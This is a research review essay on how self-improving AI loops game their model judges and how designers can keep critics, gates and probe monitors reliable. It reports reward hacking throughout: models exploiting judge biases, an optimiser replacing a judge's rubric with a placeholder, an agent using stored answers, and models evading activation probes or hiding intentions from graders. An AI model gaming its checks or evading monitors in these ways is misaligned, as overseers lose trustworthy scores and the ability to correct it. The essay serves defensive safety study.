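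The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used these tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and planted tricks, varying the share of each trick. They then trained it against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 runs in the main set, the model learned to exploit at least one trick, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. Picking the trick that most often fooled the judge would have correctly predicted which came first in 6 of those runs, and picking the trick the model produced most often would have done so in 2.

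Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation would begin. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it started. In six further runs, only two tricks were planted, in about 3% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and advance predictions of which trick would be exploited first were correct in all six. The predictions were also correct in three of four runs where the researchers blocked one trick with a fixed rule.

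The blocking runs also show that a single patch can achieve little. In two of them, the researchers blocked the trick that the model had exploited first in the original run. The model exploited another trick only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In other runs, a second trick with low initial exposure later overtook the first because the judge accepted the second more often. Initial exposure predicts which trick the model will exploit first, so a designer has to measure exposure again to predict the next one.

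All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. GRPO compares answers within a group, so an accepted cheat gets a larger reward when few other answers in the group are accepted. This reward was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The formula is specific to GRPO, but ranking variants by score may have a similar effect, since a cheat has the biggest lead when honest variants score badly. Agents that concentrate on tasks they have failed may therefore be working on the tasks where cheating is rewarded most.

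A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide here to whether the model would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its base model was only 93.3% accurate, but the model exploited it in just one. The fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit because it accepted several of the worthless answers far more often.

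This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's finding that more capable judges were harder to fool, because the two studies tested different weaknesses. Wang's judges graded fluent solutions that contained a mistake, which skill at mathematics helps to catch. The judges in the loophole study graded answers that contained no mathematics. A judge can be excellent at telling right from wrong solutions and still fail on inputs that no honest student would write, so a critic needs testing on both kinds of input. Wang also limits his result to general-purpose models not trained as verifiers.

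Because the tricks were planted, these results are better evidence about order than about frequency. In the three runs without planted tricks, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. That is reassuring for a small model whose training data contains no such tricks. A loop that trains on its own stored attempts could be at greater risk, because a few successful cheats in the archive would have the same effect as planted tricks. The method also covers only tricks that somebody has already listed.

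### When the loop rewrites prompts

Loops that don't change the model's weights make far fewer attempts than loops that do. Each run in the loophole study generated 76,800 answers, while the Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80 variants. But a capable model writes each change after reading what went wrong last time, so it may need far fewer attempts to find what a judge scores highly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production. One model, the *optimiser*, rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance or assessed code, and judges scored many of the results. This setup is closer to a self-improving agent than the training experiments are, because the rewritten prompt persists.

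In one of the loops, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each defect with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser produced a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with fixed wording full of those terms, and the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent was no more precise at finding defects than before, so in the earlier equation, B rose greatly while r_true did not change.

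Nobody had told the optimiser about the judge's preference. The change broke no rule, and each explanation might have looked unusually professional. A held-out test marked by the same judge would not have revealed the problem, because the new wording would have raised the scores there too. Precision revealed it because that measure didn't depend on the judge's preference.

Loops that improve a judge have the same problem. Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 repositories until the judge's code-quality ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, the judge matched 28 of the 54 repositories in the full suite (51.9%). If the suite includes the 15 used for tuning, as its description implies, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

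The drop is an imperfect measure of agreement with people, because senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to imitate those engineers had rated the rest, and some of the mismatches could be that model's errors. Still, a designer who had looked only at the 80% on the tuning subset would have used a much weaker judge in the loop than they expected.

Rewriting the judge's rubric didn't raise its agreement on the full suite. Over four rounds, Wahi's team tightened the definitions, added checking steps and capped the scores of code with two known kinds of memory leak, and agreement went from 46.3% to 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% only when they made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is a gain of five repositories, all from one family of models, so these results don't establish that better rubrics never help. But they do suggest that adding a principle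 to a critic's constitution won't always change its verdicts as intended.

In the oddest failure, from an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote answers without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in each missing rating as 3 out of 5. The human ratings were closer on average to a constant 3 than to the judge's earlier scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder.

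### The case for deterministic checks

Wahi concludes that a model judge should advise a loop and never have the last word. Ordinary program code with fixed rules should be able to reject a change whatever the judge thinks of it. If M is 1 when a proposed change p passes the mechanical checks, T is 1 when a model reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training tasks, the loop applies p to the current prompt S only if

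M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and new examples, search for added instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works with the software around it and keeps its required output format. The argument for them is that an optimiser can learn which wording gets a model reviewer to approve a change, but wording has no effect on a program that counts edits. Under this rule, the reviewer can still block a change but can no longer approve one alone.

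Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over roughly 50 iterations. Six were changes that lowered the pass rate after the model reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another three contained instructions to use files or commands. These nine cases are fair evidence that the checks are useful.

The remaining four are less convincing. Two were rejections for too many examples, which happened because the written instructions allowed the optimiser more examples than the program did. Another was the deleted rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit had caught. The last was an agent that found stored answers and so passed a test case no honest agent could pass. The work had no comparison loop without the checks, and outsiders can't repeat it because the systems are internal.

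Fixed checks have the same weakness as specific rules in a constitution, since the search for added commands catches only the phrasings its author thought of. The rule R(S with p) ≥ R(S) also offers no protection when a judge supplies the pass rate, as the prompt full of favoured terms would easily have satisfied it.

The reviewer is meant as a defence, but allowing retries exposes it to the same optimisation pressure. When it rejects a change, the optimiser sees the objections and may revise the change, up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a version accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more likely to satisfy the reviewer. A constitutional critic that explains its vetoes has the same problem, because the agent can also use a helpful explanation to learn what to hide.

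### From mathematics to harm

None of these four studies optimised an agent against a critic that was looking for harm. The mechanism should carry over, because a critic of harm also has biases and optimisation would also select for outputs that exploit them. The error rates probably won't carry over, because the models in training had at most 4 billion parameters and some newer judges are much harder to fool with known tricks. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on the same worthless answers, it accepted each one on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, resisted nearly all of them but accepted one on 84.7% of problems.

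The pressure on the critic also differs. In the mathematics experiments, the judge's approval was the entire reward, so exploiting any flaw in the judge could raise the reward. With a gate, a variant gains nothing from scoring above the pass mark, and an undetected violation benefits it only if the violation also raises its task score, as hard-coded answers do. The critic's accuracy should therefore fall faster on cheating than on incidental harm, such as a leak in a tool that was selected for other reasons. Incidental harm can still build up behind a gate, because the gate removes only the kinds the critic recognises and later variants inherit the rest. A penalty keeps up the pressure for longer because it has no pass mark.

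Harm is also harder to measure than a wrong numerical answer. A program compared each final number with the correct one, which showed Wang that his judges were failing. Many principles in a constitution have no answer key, so the critic's verdict may be the only regular measurement. If the critic began to pass harmful variants, the violation score would improve and the loop would appear to be getting safer.

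Wahi's examples that come closest to harm involve code that had not been optimised against the judge. One library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge also gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service with a memory leak that would eventually crash it, while a human expert gave it 1. These are selected cases, so they don't provide an error rate, but they show that a judge can describe roughly what dangerous code does and still approve it. The mistakes all favour code that looks well made, so an agent optimised against the judge could consistently raise its scores by making its code look that way.

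If a critic reads the agent's reasoning, penalising what the agent writes there can also teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines therefore recommend keeping the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A gate could have a similar effect without any training if it rejected variants that wrote down their plans to cheat and accepted those that cheated without saying so.

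## What keeps a critic reliable over many generations?

Even a critic that makes no mistakes can leave an unsafe agent running, because its verdict describes conditions at the time of the test and the loop may rely on it long afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They used small programs that carry out a request only if they judge it to be authorised. A fixed language model, the *editor*, repeatedly rewrites the program, usually to make it cheaper to run. The evaluator is ordinary code, not a constitutional critic. It records actions separately from the program's own output, so a variant can't pass by leaving an unauthorised action out of its output or by refusing every request.

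### A permission that went out of date

The starting program requests permission from the service before each protected action, which uses 12 units. An obvious way to use fewer is to store the answer with the version number of the user's access token, which takes only one unit to look up. The program then reuses the stored answer as long as the number stays the same. This change passed all the initial tests, but none of them included a case where a permission could lapse without the number changing.

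The researchers then changed the rules so that one permission could depend on another. Suppose a manager lends an assistant access to a file and later loses that access. The assistant should lose it too, but the version number on the assistant's token doesn't change, so the more efficient program still opens the file. The starting program still behaves correctly because it checks permission every time.

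Zhang and colleagues ran 48 improvement histories, with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source search system, and half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. After eight iterations, they introduced either the borrowed permissions or a similar change, along with tests that covered it.

In 22 of the 48 histories, an unsafe program stayed in place because of old scores, even though the archive also held a correct one. In one history, the unsafe program came from iteration 3 and had a stored score of 0.108, but it would have scored zero on the new tests. Correct programs appeared at iterations 9 and 13, yet the loop was still selecting the unsafe one at iteration 100.

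The remedy is a *score refresh*, which retests the stored programs under the current rules and rebuilds the rankings from the results. In that history, the refresh switched to the program from iteration 13 before the editor wrote anything new. The table compares the two approaches after 60 iterations. A fully correct program must also complete the work that the rules permit.

| Result, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
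|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The independent tests used the same rules in new combinations, such as several tokens with interleaved requests. One of the three remaining failures came from storing a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision about request B look current. More rescoring on the original tests would not have found this fault.

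A single refresh isn't enough to keep a critic reliable either. In a longer run that always selected by current tests, one history was correct at iteration 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, with a new program causing each relapse.

All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sonnet's faulty programs mostly failed to do permitted work. But on a task built around Casbin, a real policy engine, reusing old scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, and these cases occurred with Sonnet. Retesting is therefore still necessary even with a better editor.

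### Why rechecking the parent isn't enough

An improvement loop chooses one program to edit next and one to run, and they can be different. In a separate experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues rechecked each choice on its own. The last two columns count selections over the six generations after the rules changed, 432 in all.

| What the loop rechecked | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe parents, of 432 | Unsafe programs run, of 432 |
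|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 47 | 132 |
| Parent only | 22 | 0 | 132 |
| Running program only | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rechecking the parent only gave the editor safe code to start from. The loop still used stored scores to choose which program to use, so it kept selecting the one with the outdated permission check. In 123 of the 132 unsafe selections, a new proposal that passed the current tests was already available.

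Rechecking the program that would run solved the problem on the original tests, even when the parent was unsafe. It raised the average number of tests per history from 439 to 540.5, or about 23%. The extra tests take modest compute when they are ordinary code, but would take more with a panel of language models. On the independent tests, two unsafe programs remained when the loop rechecked only the running program, and none remained when it also rechecked the parent. The difference is small, but it is a reason to recheck both.

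Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each evaluation used, so that the loop can detect outdated results. For a constitutional critic, that record should include the version of the constitution and the model that judged the variant. An amendment, a new tool or a different critic model would then trigger a recheck before the variant ran again.

A change of the agent's own model should trigger one too, because a gate can gradually let an agent lose safeguards that appear redundant. *Masked Erosion* (2026) is about this problem. As an invented example, suppose an agent's prompt forbids sending private data to strangers, and its model would refuse to do so anyway. A variant without the instruction behaves the same in every test, so the gate admits it. If the owner later switches to a more compliant model, neither protection remains. *Masked Erosion* points out that such a deletion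 passes even a check that the edited safeguard still behaves like the original, if the check uses the current model. A critic that reads the diff has an advantage here because it can see the deleted line.

### When every proposal fails

Rejecting a change leaves the old code running, which is safe only while that code is sound. Most gates, including the one in Ouroboros, are designed as if rejection were always safe.

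In the authorisation experiments, the editor makes two proposals in each generation, and the loop tests them alongside the current program. If any of the three pass, the loop selects from those. If none passes, the usual rule keeps the current program running, even though the loop has detected that it fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule for which program to keep when every proposed repair fails. They took 42 programs that had already failed and asked each of two editor models to repair all 42. Every proposal failed in 6 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Sonnet. In these 14 cases, keeping the current program always left an unsafe program in place, while restoring the starting program always gave a safe one. In a longer experiment, the loop selected an unsafe program 346 times after full testing began, each time by keeping code it had just rejected. Qwen3 Coder, which often failed to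 produce a repair, accounted for 345 of these selections.

The loop needs a different rule for this case, called *validated rollback*, which restores an earlier program that passes the current tests. Having passed the old tests isn't enough. In each of 72 histories, researchers checked the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. The starting program was still correct in all 72 histories, but a designer can't count on that, because in another experiment a new requirement for receipts made every stored program invalid, including the starting one.

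*Pausing* is the remaining option when no stored program passes. The loop stops the agent until the editor produces one that passes, which took one generation in 23 of the 24 receipt histories and two in the other. Rollback is better when it is available because the agent can keep working. Pausing prevents unauthorised actions but also stops useful ones, so it suits a coding assistant better than a service whose interruption could hurt someone. Such a service needs a simple fallback that people have checked in advance.

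The editor can repair a different program from the one that runs during the repair. From the same 42 failures, the three weaker editors left 14 programs unsafe after six generations when they edited the failed program, and one when they edited the starting program. Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all the programs either way.

These precautions reduced efficiency somewhat. Over 288 runs, a loop that began full testing only in the fourth generation cut service costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its final programs were fully correct. Validated rollback cut costs by 43.5%, and all 288 of its final programs were correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded the savings when each version did only one batch of work before being replaced. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 35% below that of the starting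 program.

The tasks were small and artificial, and the evaluator was reliable on what it tested. In a more realistic trial with airline and retail conversations, the researchers found no clear sign that evolution made unauthorised actions more frequent. The experiments are good evidence about how a loop should use a critic's verdicts, but a constitutional critic would add its own errors to every recheck.

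### What a gate can guarantee

A recheck is only as reliable as its tests, and a loop that keeps running will use those tests to make hundreds of decisions. Three kinds of gate offer some assurance about the whole sequence of decisions.

The simplest safeguard is *held-out selection*. The agent learns from one set of tasks, and the loop keeps a change only if the score on a separate set doesn't fall. If the separate set stays fixed and the same agent always gets the same score on it, that score can never get worse. Performance on other tasks can still fall, because the loop may gradually select changes that suit only the tasks in that set.

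Fresh tasks avoid that problem but add noise. Suppose the current agent solves 70% of all possible tasks and a proposed version solves 68%. If each attempts 100 fresh tasks with independent results, the worse version will score at least as well about 40% of the time. If 20 proposals were each two points worse than the current version, about eight would pass. The true success rate would then fall by about 16 points, even though each accepted version scored at least as well as the one it replaced. Held-out selection also doesn't protect abilities or behavior that the tasks don't measure.

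A *statistical gate* limits the total risk of such mistakes by giving the loop a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, the gate might allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first proposal, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous chance on each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the loop runs.

The gate also has to allow for the loop checking results as they arrive, since stopping at a lucky moment would spoil an ordinary significance test. An *anytime-valid* test works like a bet against the claim that the variant is unsafe. As an illustration, define an unsafe variant as one that violates a rule in at least 5% of cases. The stake starts at 1. Each clean test multiplies it by

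0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.042,

and each violation multiplies it by

0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

If the variant is unsafe, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For the first proposal, α is 0.025, so the gate admits the variant when the stake reaches 40. That takes 90 clean tests, or 129 if one violation occurs. Later proposals need more tests because they get smaller shares of the budget. The tenth needs 241 clean tests.

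This guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever admitting a variant that violates the rule in 5% or more of cases. The guarantee holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real use, the agent has no influence over them, and the verdicts are correct. If the critic missed half of all violations, a true rate of 9% would look like 4.5%, and the gate could readily admit the variant.

Tests chosen to expose faults find them more efficiently than a fair sample does, but they can't estimate how often those faults occur in normal use, so a loop would need both. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests a proposed memory with cases chosen to refute it, including cases at the boundary of where its lesson applies and old cases that the agent should still handle. With about eight tests per update, these tests found roughly twice as many bad updates as randomly selected ones.

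*Formal specifications* give the strongest guarantee. In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an agent program and attaches a contract in formal logic to each call the program makes to a model. If the output breaks the contract, the program discards it and tries again. If the attempts keep failing, the program uses a fallback that the system has already proved to comply.

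In a hypothetical program that issues refunds, the contract could require that the order belong to the customer and that the refund not exceed the price, and the fallback could pass the case to a person. The system then proves that the whole program meets its requirements whatever the model's weights are, so later training for self-improvement can change the weights without invalidating the proof.

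Banerjee and colleagues report that their agents violated no constraints and outperformed unconstrained agents. Their tests covered program verification, symbolic mathematics and customer-service tasks with written policies, and the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML added scientific discovery. The proof covers only what the contracts state. In the permission example, if the contract had allowed an action whenever the token's version number was unchanged, the proof would have been valid and the agent would still have opened the file.

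A principle such as "avoid harm" is hard to certify by any of these methods because a program can't compute whether it holds. A designer can replace it with narrower rules, such as a ban on writing outside one folder, but those rules will miss some harms. The designer could instead define harm as whatever the critic flags, but the certificate would then cover only the critic's verdicts, not actual harm. A statistical gate could use human judgements, but people disagree about harm, and rare disasters require enormous samples. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 tests in which it never occurs.

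### Steering training away from brittle errors

Where no certificate is possible, a designer can try to keep the agent away from the places where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that these are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when it has one particular format. Small changes to the model then change the reward sharply. *Gradient regularisation* discourages training from settling there by maximising

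expected proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where the gradient measures how steeply the expected reward responds to small changes in the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument connects steepness to mistakes by the judge. Assume that the true quality of similar answers differs only a little. If the judge gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. In their proof, the judge's extra error is at least

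2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P,

where P is the chance of drawing two similar answers whose scores differ by more than K, Lδ is the largest true difference between answers that similar, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. A flatter peak makes such pairs less likely, so P falls and the guaranteed error shrinks.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Gradient regularisation kept the true reward higher than in training without it, where the gradient grew as hacking began and the true reward collapsed. The judge was given the correct answers, unlike the Qwen judge of the same size in Wang's experiments, where training made the model less accurate. Across Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, gradient regularisation also did better than the usual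 remedy of penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour.

The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text consists of separate words and has no obvious measure of distance. The proof also doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a wide, flat region, such as those from a judge that scores longer answers slightly higher. Gradient regularisation should therefore help more against exploits that fail after small changes than against broad biases. It also requires training the weights, because a rewritten harness has no such gradient. A rough equivalent for harness edits would be to reword a variant's code comments and explanations and check whether the critic's verdict changes, though none of these studies tried this.

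### Monitors that read internal states

Another way to avoid being fooled by polished text is to read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognize the patterns of activation that accompany a forbidden action. Retraining the agent can shift those patterns, so a probe built on one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) may not work on the next.

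The most encouraging evidence comes from *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns activations into features much as a transcoder does. The study kept the autoencoder fixed while reinforcement learning changed a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then compared the old and new checkpoints on identical text. The final checkpoints kept 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features. The autoencoder helped assign credit for good answers during training, but it wasn't a misconduct detector, so evading it would have earned the model little reward. A safety monitor may also depend on a rare feature outside the top 1,000.

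A monitor can become less reliable when training penalises what it detects. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model combined numbers to reach a target and could cheat through a prohibited tool call. The researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations, then lowered the reward for attempts with high probe readings. The model cheated less, and the improvement carried over to chess puzzles that it hadn't trained on. However, the original probe was less reliable at some later checkpoints. A newly fitted probe scored between 0.97 and 0.98 at every checkpoint, apparently on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the activations still contained the information that the original probe had become worse at detecting.

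In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a simple probe used a fixed boundary to separate harmless from harmful activations. Training the model against a frozen probe moved its activations across that boundary, so the probe missed harmful content. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by as much as 90 degrees, which left no overlap with the original direction. The harmful signal remained readable throughout.

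A falling alarm rate is ambiguous when the same monitor supplies the training penalty, because the agent may be behaving better or may have learned to evade the monitor. The title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarizes the danger. The loop needs a separate test of behaviour, or at least a freshly fitted probe that plays no part in training. To refit the probe, someone has to supply current examples of the forbidden behaviour, and these won't include a new kind of cheating.

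The alarm threshold can also go out of date. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its probe's threshold so that 5% of harmless validation examples set off an alarm. If an update raised every reading by the same amount, the probe would still rank harmful cases above harmless ones, but false alarms could become much more common, and a gate that used the probe would then reject more sound variants.

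*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a repair that describes each activation by its angles to the activations of 315 reference prompts in the same model. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. The researchers call a probe stale if its AUC falls by at least five percentage points after an update. This threshold is a useful trigger for refitting the probe, provided that the loop keeps labelled examples for measuring AUC.

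### Repairing the critic

When designers find a flaw in a critic, they naturally add a rule against the trick that exposed it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when this is done repeatedly. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, to see whether a model pursuing a high score would rediscover them.

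The model, from the Qwen family, reads the rules and proposes a strategy in plain English. A second language model, which never changes, simulates the consequences and scores them. After each iteration, the system writes a patch against every successful exploit and adds it to the rules. A strategy that breaks a patch gets no reward. A valid one gets

reward = η + q,

where η is 1 if the strategy beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is its rank within the group, from 0 to 1. The patches therefore work much like a growing constitution with a gate.

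In the airline example, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. One of its strategies was to book a cheaper, longer journey and get off at the connection, with only hand luggage and no frequent-flyer account on the booking. This strategy involved nine of the ten loopholes that the amendments had closed.

Across the 32 real systems, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes with training. The same model with fixed weights, prompted repeatedly with its own growing list of patches, found only 42.81%.

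Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the systems. Most reached their highest scores early, but new loopholes accumulated until the end. Later strategies often used the same mechanism with wording adapted to the patches, which made them harder to recognise. This happened because many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without removing the reason it was rewarded. Many of these later strategies scored poorly, so the patches may have limited the rewards of cheating even though they didn't stop it.

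Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem either. Multiplying them by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. A strategy that technically follows the rules may incur no penalty to multiply. The model was also a poor critic of its own work, flagging only 37% of its loopholes when asked. It was weakest on ambiguous procedures and on interactions between institutions.

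SocioHack is a simulation, and language models decided both what each strategy achieved and whether it matched a known loophole. In a sample of 100 matches, the judge model agreed with the human verdict on 93. The model that produced the strategies was optimising plans for other institutions, not its own harness. The pattern is still a reason to doubt that patching can perfect a critic, because an improvement loop applies the same kind of pressure.

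### Critics that evolve with the agent

Letting the critic evolve automatically would produce patches faster, but each patch would still come only after someone or something had detected an exploit. If the critic were as weak as the SocioHack model was at judging itself, most loopholes would go undetected and therefore unpatched.

What the critic is rewarded for matters even more. A loop that kept whichever critic led to the highest agent scores would favour lenient critics. The critic therefore needs a separate objective, such as catching violations confirmed by an independent test while approving variants known to be sound. People should control the examples for that test, and some should come from new attacks, since a critic could otherwise learn to recognise only old ones.

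Each new critic makes the old verdicts out of date. The loop should rescore the archive with the new critic before comparing old variants with new ones, as it should after a rule change. If the new critic rejects the running agent, the loop can roll back to a variant that passes, or pause if none does. Before rejecting the whole archive, it should check that the new critic isn't too strict.

Some repairs don't require the critic to evolve. The gate in *DoppelVet* needed only a second version to compare, and its verifier did not have to be retrained. Similarly, keeping the record of tool calls outside the agent's code would have protected the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector without any new principle.
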